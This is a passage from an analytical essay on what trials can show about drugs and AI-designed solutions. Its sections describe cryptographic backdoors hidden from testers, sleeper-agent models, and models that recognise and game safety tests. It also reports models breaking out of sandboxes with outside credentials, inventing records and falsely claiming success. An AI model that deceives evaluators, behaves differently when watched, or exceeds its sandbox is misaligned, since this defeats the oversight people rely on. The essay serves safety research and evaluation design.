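Each step in the chain multiplies the ones before it. If $a$ is the share of mothers who learn what workers teach them, $b$ the share of those who control the family's food, and $c$ the share of those whose children actually get more to eat, the programme helps a fraction

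$$a\times b\times c$$

of the children. Suppose that in the first place these are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, so that it helps 58 children in every 100. If the second place has the same teaching but the other two shares are 0.4 and 0.5, it helps 16. An evaluation in the first place measures only the 58. Even a perfect randomised trial there, with a million families in it, would not have separated $b$ from $c$ or shown that either could be different elsewhere.

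Cartwright describes this with two principles. The first, that teaching mothers about nutrition improves their children's diet, was true in Tamil Nadu and mostly false in Bangladesh. The second is that teaching works when it reaches the people who obtain and share out the food and who put the child first. It was probably true in both places, but in Bangladesh mothers often weren't those people. Somebody who knew the second principle and a little about Bangladeshi households could have predicted the disappointing result, and could have taught husbands and mothers-in-law as well.

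This required knowing what the programme depended on, but not how protein builds muscle. If an AI planner designed such a programme without giving reasons, officials would have the 58 but no way to tell which facts about a new country mattered.

A pilot in a few hundred Bangladeshi villages would have shown the weak result within a few years and saved the cost of a national programme, even if nobody learned about the mothers-in-law. Piloting works for nutrition, where villages are plentiful and a failed pilot does little harm. But the officials would still not know how to repair the programme, and they would need another pilot for the next country.

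### The probability of a flaw after a pass

All these cases fit one calculation. Let $p$ be the probability, before the trial, that a solution has a certain hidden flaw. Let $d$ be the trial's detection rate for that flaw. A flawed solution passes with probability $1-d$, and a sound one always passes, so the share of all solutions that pass is $(1-p)+p(1-d)=1-pd$. The probability that a solution which passed has the flaw anyway is therefore

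$$P(\text{flaw}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 drugs have the flaw, so that $p=0.1$. If the trial catches 90 of the 100, ten flawed drugs pass along with the 900 sound ones, and the probability of a flaw after a pass is $10/910$, or about 0.011. If it catches only 10, then 90 flawed drugs pass with the same 900, and the probability is $90/990$, or about 0.091. A drug that passes has the same clean result in either trial, but the first trial cuts the risk to about a ninth of the original 0.1 and the second hardly changes it.

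The Chicago trial of DES had no chance of detecting harm to the daughters, so it left the probability of that harm unchanged. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a programme of 3,000 patients has at most a 26% chance of detecting the harm. Finding no case would therefore lower a prior probability of 10% to about 7.6% at best.

A solution usually has several possible flaws, and trials detect some more reliably than others. Suppose one flaw is present in 5% of drugs and trials catch it 95% of the time, while another is equally common but trials catch it only 5% of the time. If a drug passes a trial, the probability that it has the first flaw falls to about 0.3%, but the probability that it has the second is still about 4.8%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the flaw the trial was bad at finding. Running the same trial again would at best lower the 4.8% to about 4.5%. A different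 kind of test would help more, but to choose one, investigators have to know what the first trial was likely to miss.

### Where the detection rate comes from

The strongest reason to think that trials still require some understanding is that a trial shows how many patients fell ill, but not what would have happened if the drug had had a flaw it lacked. Someone has to work that out using knowledge from outside the trial. They need some idea of how rare a rare harm would be, how late a late one would appear, or what is different about a new country.

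To judge how a drug or an AI design will do in cases its trial did not include, people need to know how similar ones fail, which is less than knowing how this one works. Regulators already separate the two. Some drugs disturb the heart's rhythm by lengthening one part of the heartbeat, which doctors can see on an electrical recording. When companies test a new drug for this, they often give some of the volunteers moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that lengthens it slightly. If the recordings don't show the antibiotic's effect, the trial was too insensitive, and its clean result for the new drug can't be trusted. Investigators can run this test without knowing how the new drug produces its benefit, but only because someone had already found that heart rhythm needed checking.

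Engineers can do the same to an opaque AI design by planting faults in copies of it and counting how many their tests catch. The count estimates $d$ for faults like the planted ones, but gives no information about faults nobody thought to plant.

Someone who wants to rely on results alone can reasonably reply that a record with similar solutions can supply the detection rate. Suppose that engineers have tested 100 earlier designs from the same AI system, and that nine failed the tests and one passed but later turned out to be flawed. Then about a tenth of the designs had flaws, the tests caught nine in ten of those, and one of the 91 designs that passed was bad. The engineers can learn this from the record without understanding any of the designs. They would also have learned from it if the tests had missed most of the flaws.

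Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third had a significant safety problem that emerged after approval, typically about four years later. Most of these problems led to a boxed warning or a safety notice, and the makers withdrew only three drugs. Doctors can use these figures for the next new drug, whether or not anyone can explain how it works, and should expect a significant safety problem to emerge about a third of the time.

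One weakness of the record is that it can include only flaws that have had time to appear. A count of problems with DES in 1965 would have missed the cancers in the daughters of women who took it while pregnant, since most of the daughters were still children. Designs from a two-year-old AI system have at most a two-year record, however many designs there are.

The other weakness is that people have to decide which earlier solutions count as similar. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about software. Two programs may come from the same company and use the same methods, but nobody has a measure of similarity that would show how far experience with one applies to the other. They ask, for example, whether a system that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to one that controls it throughout the flight. Even if people settle that, short records prove little. If a method has succeeded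 $n$ times out of $n$, and people had no opinion about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

After 20 successes and no failures, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next case succeeds at $21/22$, which leaves about a 4.5% chance of failure. For a chip this hardly matters, because engineers will measure the next one too. It would matter a great deal for a national electricity market, and the 20 successes would probably have been with something much smaller, such as plans for a town's power supply. Whether a town's plan is similar enough to a country's depends on what can go wrong only in a country, such as a failure that spreads from region to region. The record of the town plans does not contain that information, so it has to come from people who know how power systems fail.

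## When the thing being tested can respond to the test

A drug harms patients at the same rate whether or not anyone is recording the harm. Investigators rely on this when they estimate how likely a trial was to reveal a flaw, but they can't always rely on it with AI. Some AI systems can tell when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. An AI planner may also have learned from thousands of earlier checks what a checker will accept. If engineers use the share of flaws they caught in last year's designs as an estimate for this year's, it may be far too high.

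### What people are testing, and who made it

Suppose an AI planner designs a valve for a chemical plant. If the planner learned from physics and old designs, and nobody rewarded it for passing the plant's tests, engineers can judge the valve by trials, as they would a drug of unknown mechanism. A metal valve behaves the same on the test bench as in the plant. Its flaws are whatever mistakes the planner happened to make, so engineers can still roughly estimate what share of flaws their tests catch by planting faults and counting how many are found.

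Suppose that developers trained the planner by rewarding it whenever a valve passed. The valve still can't respond to a test, but training has removed the flaws that the tests catch and left the ones they miss. Before training, as with the drugs in the earlier calculation, 100 of every 1,000 valves might have been flawed and the tests might have caught 90 of those, so about 1.1% of the approved valves were flawed. Training might halve the number of flawed valves to 50, all with flaws that the tests can't detect. All 1,000 valves would then pass, and 5% of the approved ones would be flawed. Although the planner would be designing better valves, approval would be much weaker evidence that a valve was sound. This could happen without any dishonesty by the planner, and a new kind of test that played no part in the training could reveal the problem.

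An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, is also hard to test because it can act differently during the test. Even a car can be programmed to do this, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, gives an example in Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught this because independent testers measured the cars on real roads and people could work out what the software was doing.

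### Arvan's argument and lithium

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks no amount of testing can show that a large language model will keep behaving well. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he compares two rules a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until it gains power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie to achieve its goals. Everything the model did before that date would fit both rules, so no research could have shown in time which one it had learned.

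He adds that there are always infinitely many harmful rules of this kind. He thinks examining a model's inner workings doesn't help, because researchers can do so only in situations they can safely create. No model has ever had power over humanity, so nobody has seen what one would do with it.

Arvan's date has passed, but anyone can substitute a later one. The trouble is that the argument then works equally well against lithium. Every trial so far fits both the claim that lithium calms mania and the claim that it calms mania until 2040 and causes it afterwards. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour "grue" to make this point. Something is grue if it is first examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet nobody expects emeralds first examined after that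 date to be blue.

A little probability shows where the argument goes wrong. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that the model follows the good rule, $B$ the hypothesis that it follows the rule that changes later, and $T$ the result of a test that both rules were certain to pass. Then

$$\frac{P(B\mid T)}{P(G\mid T)}=\frac{P(B)}{P(G)}.$$

As Arvan says, the test doesn't change the ratio, but the ratio may have been tiny to begin with. Nothing in a salt could make its effect change in 2040, so the hypothesis that it will deserves almost no weight, and surviving every trial doesn't make it more likely. Arvan argues that because infinitely many bad rules fit the data, people would "probably" discover a misaligned model too late. But the number of rules doesn't settle their probability, just as engineers have good reason to draw a simple curve through their measurements even though infinitely many others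 fit.

His remedy has the same problem. He thinks we can get adequate behaviour from AI only the way we get it from each other, through police, armies and social pressure. But the evidence that these work on people is also finite, and it is consistent with a person obeying the law only until he is powerful enough to ignore it.

The argument is still useful because it directs attention to the ratio. Any reason to think that behaviour depends on the test makes $P(B)$ larger. The Volkswagen case had two such reasons, since the cars could detect a laboratory test and the company gained by passing it. Neither reason applies to lithium, but both apply to many AI systems, which can now recognise a test and which developers reward for performing well in training.

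### Flaws that no efficient test can find

Computer scientists Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a more specific result than Arvan's in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank checks the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it change any decision by slightly altering the application. The company could then charge customers to learn which last few digits of the loan amount will guarantee approval.

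The method uses a digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can verify. The altered model checks the unimportant digits of each application for a valid signature. If it finds one, it changes the decision, and otherwise it gives the same answer as the original. To find a single application on which the two models differ, the bank would have to forge a signature. If this were as hard as guessing one particular 128-bit string, a tester trying a billion strings a second would need about 5 billion trillion years on average.

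Goldwasser and colleagues also found a stronger version for two simple kinds of model. The dishonest company trains the model on the right data with the right method and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. The backdoor then stays hidden even from someone who has all the model's weights and training data.

The proofs assume that the trainer is dishonest and that testers have only practical computers. They also assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer. The security of digital signatures depends on the same assumption. The proofs don't show that ordinary training produces such flaws by accident, or that anyone has planted one in a commercial system. The signature method hides the flaw only from people who test the model from outside, so somebody who inspects the weights might find the part that checks signatures. The stronger version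 applies only to models far simpler than today's language models.

The bank has some defences that don't require finding the flaw. It could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company had used them. It could train the model a little further, although the signature backdoors can be built to survive this. It could add random noise to each application to spoil the signature, but only if it knew roughly how large the company's alterations were.

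Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on what an attacker can hide. If the attacker can influence the model only through the labels on its training examples, the model must learn the secret trigger from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. In experiments on four language models, attackers and defenders both succeeded when the secret was simple and both failed when it was hard. But the defender needs examples that set off the backdoor, and someone testing an unexplained solution usually has none. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers.

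A planner that writes software or trains another AI model is in the same position as the bank's contractor. If people have reason to distrust the planner, outside tests give them little protection against this kind of sabotage, even if its work passes them all. A planner that designs a valve has much less scope for such sabotage, because a valve can't check a signature.

### Karnofsky's four problems

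An AI agent can hide misbehavior without cryptography if it can tell when the misbehavior would be noticed. Karnofsky contrasts AI safety with medicine, where each stage of testing predicts the next reasonably well, and gives four reasons why tests of an AI agent may not be as predictive.

He names one after the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean until investigators exposed a sophisticated doping programme. If developers change how they train a system and then catch it deceiving people less often, it may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving them or at judging when they would catch it.

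The King Lear problem is that how people behave before they gain power may not show how they will behave afterwards. Lear's two older daughters flattered him while he was deciding who would inherit his kingdom, and showed their contempt once they had it. An AI system may likewise behave well only while people can shut it down, and, as Carlsmith noted, they can't safely test this by giving it real power. Drug trials don't have this difficulty, because a drug has the same effect on a patient whoever is in charge.

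When Karnofsky wrote, AI systems were also too weak to show the behaviour that worried him, so researchers were like doctors who could experiment only on mice. This problem has since shrunk. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes AI agents that look for misbehaviour in the company's models. The agents found models that used other people's credentials to complete a task, and models that replaced lost records with invented ones without telling the user.

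The last problem is that future systems may be so much more capable than people that methods that worked on earlier systems fail without anyone noticing. He compares this to preparing for a first meeting with extraterrestrials. This problem is the hardest of the four to assess because there is no earlier case to learn from.

### Models that researchers trained to hide something

Researchers have tested part of the Armstrong problem by deliberately training models to behave badly. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. When the researchers searched for prompts that provoked bad behaviour and trained against them, some models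 learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they looked safer but still had the flaw.

The misbehavior turned out to be easier to detect than to remove. A few months later, Anthropic researchers reported that a simple statistical test of the models' internal activity predicted almost perfectly whether a model was about to misbehave. In 2025, Anthropic gave four teams a model it had trained to pursue a hidden goal. Three teams found the goal. The fourth, which could only question the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

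Researchers deliberately planted the flaw in all these experiments. *Sleeper Agents* is good evidence that ordinary safety training can leave a hidden rule in place, but it doesn't show that models acquire such rules by themselves. The detection results may also be too optimistic, because a flaw that arose by accident might be harder to detect.

### Models that notice the test

Models can become aware that they are being tested without anyone training them to. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, published a study of covert actions such as lying, withholding information and deliberately doing badly on a test. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a written set of rules against such behaviour,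 then tested them in more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

These results would be spectacular for a drug, but the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in the study. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the reasoning, and rarer when they added such remarks. Some of the improvement therefore came from the models recognising a test, and nobody could say how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

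Models' awareness of being tested has grown since then. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that this awareness rose in Chinese models from almost none to nearly the American level in a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among these models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that two models Anthropic released in November, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

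Anthropic also measures a model's unspoken awareness of being tested. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each test, and an AI judge scores the signs of awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness seems to have affected a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of tests, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

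That gap affects how to read Anthropic's other results. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and most could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 may have done so less often because it was better at recognizing the test, but the results for Opus 5.5 suggest that awareness isn't the whole explanation. Opus 5.5 used outside credentials or files in only 3.3% of scenarios, although its awareness score was almost the same as that of Mythos 5.1. This comparison is rough because the awareness scores and the sandbox results come from different tests.

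In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line telling it that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the result very tentative, since the experiment took a couple of days and used one environment.

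OpenAI found the opposite effect in a larger study, which compared how often six models respected warnings in tests and in similar real uses of Codex, the company's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the tests, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' output described the situation as a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their success depended on how they interpreted the test. Models that correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they treated the warnings as a trick. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

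Other research has found hardly any effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models changed their behavior by more than one percentage point when they had reason to think developers were watching. It also cites work in which a model's remarks about being tested had little influence on what it did next.

The mixed results are bad news for anyone who wants to correct the scores. Suppose that a model misbehaves at a rate $m$ in real use, never misbehaves in a test it recognises, and recognises a share $a$ of its tests. The tests will show a rate of

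$$(1-a)\,m.$$

If $m$ is 10% and $a$ is 0.8, the tests show 2%. Anyone who knew $a$ could work backwards to the true rate. The rule of three would also be easy to adjust. After 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the risk would normally be 1 in 1,000. If the model had recognised 43% of them, only 1,710 would count, and the limit would be about 1 in 570. If it had recognised 99%, only 30 would count, and the limit would be 1 in 10. But both adjustments work only if awareness always makes models behave better, and in OpenAI's study it often made them behave worse. Measuring $a$ is also difficult. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more often than its methods can detect.

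### Errors where reviewers don't look

A planner can mislead its reviewers even if it doesn't notice that it is being tested. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make this argument about AI systems that do alignment research, assuming that the systems aren't trying to sabotage anything.

They are concerned with work that has no clear standard of success and that people are known to judge badly, such as deciding how far an experiment on a small model applies to a much larger one. Like Wentworth, they expect that training a system on human approval will leave the mistakes that reviewers miss. This is the valve problem with human reviewers as the test. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For instance, an AI system doing research might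 name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test.

They also worry about how to combine evidence from several papers. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a new system is safe, and that each was certain to reach this conclusion if the system is safe and had a one in three chance of reaching it if not. Starting from even odds and treating the papers as independent, the chance of danger is about 1 in 59,000, because $3^{10}=59{,}049$. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and all would have found the system safe in that case, the chance of danger is about 1 in 11. This can happen even if none of the papers contains a mistake that a reviewer could find. Papers by copies of one AI model are especially likely to share an assumption.

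Bowkis and colleagues don't expect later work to expose such errors in time. Much like Yudkowsky, they think people might release a dangerous system first.

Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often AI research contains errors that reviewers miss, and human researchers also write to please reviewers. But there is evidence that the pressure produces cheating. They cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People catch many of these cases easily, as Anthropic's staff caught the cheating by its automated researchers. To find out how many cases people miss, Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment in which one team has an AI system hide errors in a set of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them.

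### More realistic tests

Testers can respond to evaluation awareness by making tests harder to recognise. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them, while another model imitates the replies of the software tools involved. Anthropic builds scenarios from records of its own staff's work. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) releases a tool that measures how easily models recognise a given test.

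Developers have to make tests realistic again for each generation of models. OpenAI says that environments which seemed realistic to one model may be obviously artificial to the next, and that a single inconsistency in a simulated reply can reveal to a model that it is being tested. The company also monitors its models during real work, where there is no test to recognise, but rare failures may take a long time to appear and monitors can miss them.

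### Looking inside the model

Another response is to stop relying on behaviour alone. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Hua and colleagues, who altered a model's internal activity so that it behaved less as if it were being tested and more as it would in real use. This is close to blinding a patient. Researchers need a control here too, because altering a model may simply make it worse at everything. A commenter on *igor ivanov s shortform* notes that Anthropic used random alterations as controls, which serve the same purpose as a placebo, but did not repeat all its alignment tests with awareness suppressed.

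Such methods give partial understanding, since they can show whether a model is treating a situation as a test without explaining how it produces a plan. Karnofsky thinks it would be much harder for a system to disguise its inner workings than its behaviour, although he doesn't rule it out. Goldwasser and colleagues' stronger result means that, for some kinds of model, even a complete inspection could miss a backdoor planted by a dishonest trainer.

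### Outside testers and trial registration

Defenders of trials can point out that drug companies also want their drugs to pass. A company with a billion dollars at stake has a strong incentive to choose an endpoint that makes its drug look good, and medicine deals with this through rules about who runs trials and who sees the results.

The lack of such rules badly distorted the published evidence. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared published trials of 12 antidepressants with the records that companies had to give the FDA. Of 74 trials, the FDA judged 38 positive, and all but one of these were published. Of the other 36, only three were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. Another 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the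 FDA's figure was 51%.

Registration makes it harder for investigators to change a trial's main outcome after seeing the results. Before enrolling anyone, they enter the trial in a public registry and state its main outcome and the planned number of patients. Leading journals made this a condition of publication in 2005, and American law has required it for most drug trials since 2007. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large heart trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, when investigators did not have to register, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Afterwards, 2 of 25 did. Standard treatment had also improved by then, which left less room for a new drug to help, so registration may not account for the whole drop.

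AI developers have begun to use outside testers. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that it and Anthropic had each run their own safety tests on the other's public models. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and another outside group tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. In its September 2026 report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said that METR's findings were consistent with its own. It also said that, after several incidents during security tests, it now rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low instead of very low. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested.

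A registry for AI tests would help most with planners that developers train to pass the tests. Developers would have to declare in advance which tests would be decisive, and report every version they tried. Otherwise they could keep retraining a planner until some version passed, and show regulators only that one.

Medicine's rules would need one change for AI. A drug company can publish its protocol years before the trial because a drug can't learn from it. If AI developers did the same, the protocol could end up in the next model's training data. They would have to leave the tests sealed with a third party, publish them after the trial, and then write new ones.

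Registration and outside testers guard against bias from the company's interest in passing. They fully answer the objection for a valve, because a valve can't help its maker pass. But an AI agent can recognise a test even if an honest outsider designed it, registered it and kept it secret, and the agent may then behave differently.

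## What replaces the trial when a plan cannot be tried safely

Honest testers and sealed tests help only when someone can run the test. Nobody can infect volunteers with anthrax to see whether a drug saves them, and a country can hardly redesign its electricity market a hundred times and compare the results. Doctors, weapons designers and climate scientists have had to decide what to accept instead of a trial.

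### Drugs against anthrax and nerve gas

In May 2002, a few months after letters containing anthrax spores killed five Americans, the FDA published the Animal Rule, which lets a company prove that a drug works by testing it on animals. The agency had proposed the rule in 1999 and loosened it after the attacks. The text reprinted in the National Research Council's *Animal Models for Assessing Countermeasures to Bioterrorism Agents* (2011) no longer requires a new product to improve on existing treatments, partly because some patients would be allergic to the existing drug.

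The rule covers only products against chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substances that kill or permanently disable people. It applies when exposing volunteers would be unethical, when accidents and attacks have given investigators no chance to study the product, and when the company can't win approval in any other way. FDA's *Animal Rule Information* then gives four conditions:

1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance does its damage and how the product prevents or substantially reduces it.
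2. The product works in more than one species expected to respond as humans would. One species is enough if researchers know that animal model well enough to predict the human response.
3. The animal study measures something clearly related to the benefit people want, which usually means survival or avoiding serious illness.
4. Investigators know enough about how the product behaves in animals and people to choose an effective human dose.

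The company must still test the drug's safety in people and plan a study of patients in case an emergency makes one possible. It must also state on the label that the evidence of benefit comes only from animals.

Pyridostigmine, the first drug approved under the rule, shows why the conditions cover mechanism. Soldiers take it before a possible attack with the nerve agent soman, which permanently disables an enzyme that muscles and nerves need. The drug occupies some of the enzyme for a few hours, so soman can't reach it, and then releases it. Combined with antidotes given after the attack, it protected monkeys far better than it protected rats and mice. Those results alone didn't show which animals people resemble. But rodents have a lot of another enzyme in their blood that neutralizes soman, and humans have little of it, so the monkeys were the better guide.

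The FDA's list of approvals under the rule has 19 entries:

| Threat | Products and year of approval |
|---|---|
| Anthrax | Raxibacumab (2012), Anthrasil (2015), BioThrax (2015), Anthim (2016), Cyfendus (2023) |
| Radiation sickness | Neupogen (2015), Neulasta (2015), Leukine (2018), Nplate (2021) |
| Plague | Levofloxacin (2012), ciprofloxacin (2015), moxifloxacin (2015) |
| Smallpox | Tecovirimat capsules (2018) and injection (2022), brincidofovir (2021) |
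| Soman | Pyridostigmine tablets (2003) and extended-release tablets (2024) |
| Cyanide | Cyanokit (2006) |
| Botulism | Botulism antitoxin (2013) |

That is 17 different products in 22 years. Many were already on sale for other illnesses. The three plague drugs are ordinary antibiotics, and doctors already used the four radiation drugs to raise patients' blood counts. Investigators had years of experience with these products' human doses and side effects, so they needed animal studies only to show that the products worked for the new use.

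Nobody knows how many of the 17 would work in an attack. The closest thing to a test involved tecovirimat, which stops smallpox and related viruses from leaving the cells they infect. It saved monkeys from a lethal dose of monkeypox virus. When that virus later spread among people, investigators ran a trial with 597 patients in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and sores healed no faster on the drug than on a placebo. The monkeys had started treatment within days of infection, and smallpox is a much deadlier disease, so the trial doesn't show that tecovirimat would fail against smallpox. Still, patients did not get the benefit doctors had hoped for, even though the drug's mechanism was clear and the animal results were excellent.

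### A treatment made for one child

In the second case, there are too few patients for a trial. KJ Muldoon, a baby in Philadelphia, had a severe form of CPS1 deficiency. His liver lacked a working enzyme to remove ammonia, which the body produces when it breaks down protein. About half of babies with the severe form die in infancy. In six months, doctors and scientists designed a gene editor to correct a single wrong letter in his DNA and tested it in cells, mice and monkeys. According to AABB's *FDA Leaders Propose New Regulatory Pathway for Bespoke Therapies* (2025), the FDA processed their application in about a week. KJ had his first dose in February 2025. Soon he could eat more protein and take less medicine. A liver biopsy to confirm the edit was too risky, so his doctors inferred it from his improvement.

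In November 2025 Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, then senior officials at the FDA, used his case to propose a "plausible mechanism pathway". The FDA's draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), followed. It covers treatments for genetic conditions so rare that a randomised trial isn't feasible. A company has to identify the abnormality that causes the disease and aim the treatment at it or something close to it in the chain of causes. It must also know how the disease usually develops without treatment, confirm that the treatment reached its target, and show that patients improved.

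The draft creates neither a new route to approval nor a new standard, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). The company still needs substantial evidence that the treatment works, normally from one adequate and well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence, such as data on the mechanism. The control can be records of untreated patients or the patient's own condition before treatment. The improvement must be one that other treatments or the disease's natural ups and downs can't reasonably explain.

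Knowing the mechanism matters more for the next patient than for the first. BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy* recalls that Peter Marks, who used to run the FDA's biologics centre, joked in 2024 that the agency couldn't receive three billion visits a year, one for each letter of the genome. Gene editors for different mutations can share almost everything except the short guide sequence that directs them to the right spot. Under the February draft, a company could win approval using data on some mutations and add others later because the mechanism is the same.

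Under a second draft, issued on 27 October 2026, the company defines limits within which its product may vary, and supports them with clinical data and with laboratory standards for safety and activity. Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026) explains that a new version within those limits usually needs only laboratory data if the link between laboratory and clinical results is well understood and predictable. Otherwise, the FDA expects clinical data.

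The numbers explain why companies want to combine their patients. If five patients take a treatment and none suffers serious harm, the 95% upper limit on the risk is

$$1-0.05^{1/5}\approx 0.45,$$

or nearly one in two. If 60 patients with 30 different mutations all come through safely, the limit falls to about 5%, but only if the 30 versions carry the same risks. Some risks come from the shared parts, such as the fatty particles that carry the editor to the liver. The guide sequence can add its own risk, since a different guide may cut the DNA somewhere unintended. The FDA accordingly wants companies to check every new version for stray edits.

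Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe, of the University of Pennsylvania, support the framework for treatments made for one patient or a few, but in Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) they worry about how far it will spread. The draft asks companies to show that a mutation is unique to the patient, but Prasad and Makary had written that the pathway would also cover common diseases, and another senior official said the FDA would not limit it to very rare ones. Fernandez Lynch and Joffe also objected that officials first announced the policy in a journal, against the agency's own rules on guidance. Their concern about scope seems justified, because people with a common disease can join a trial, and a plausible mechanism was the main argument for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug its maker abandoned.

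Neither draft is binding. The FDA's page still listed the February document as a draft in June 2026, and the agency took comments on the October draft until 27 November. Makary and Prasad have both left, but their successors are continuing the policy. A broader initiative on rare diseases was open for comment until 11 December, according to Legal 500's *FDA Signals A “Fit-for-Purpose” Era For Rare Disease Developers* (2026).

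### Do regulators ask for understanding when trials are missing?

These two cases suggest that regulators demand an understanding of the mechanism when they can't have a trial. Lithium would fail the Animal Rule, and so would an AI-designed antidote that saved every monkey for reasons nobody could explain. The FDA could approve either after good trials in people. A third policy also supports this. In February 2026 Makary and Prasad wrote that one good trial with confirmatory evidence would normally be enough for any new drug, but Arnold & Porter note that the FDA may still ask for two if a drug has a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific mechanism of action".

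There are exceptions, such as general anaesthetics, whose effect is obvious. The February draft makes a similar exception for effects that are dramatic, rapid and unlikely to have happened on their own. In a declared emergency, the FDA can also authorise an unapproved drug if it is reasonable to believe that the drug may be effective, and the law doesn't require a known mechanism. Someone dying of nerve gas would be right to take an antidote even if nobody knew how it worked.

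Understanding also never replaces testing altogether under these rules. A company using the plausible mechanism framework must still show that its patients got better, and a company using the Animal Rule must run controlled studies in animals. Witcher therefore exaggerates in *Does The FDA's Plausible Mechanism Pathway Revolutionize The Way All Risks Are Analyzed?* when he describes the framework as the first guidance to move risk analysis from data to mechanism.

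The inference therefore holds in a narrower form. When investigators test a stand-in, such as a monkey or a dish of cells, somebody has to understand why the result should carry over to the patient. Under the October draft, regulators would explicitly consider whether the link between laboratory and clinical results is well understood. Such rules guard against failures like TGN1412, but they reflect only what regulators consider prudent and may be too cautious.

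### TGN1412

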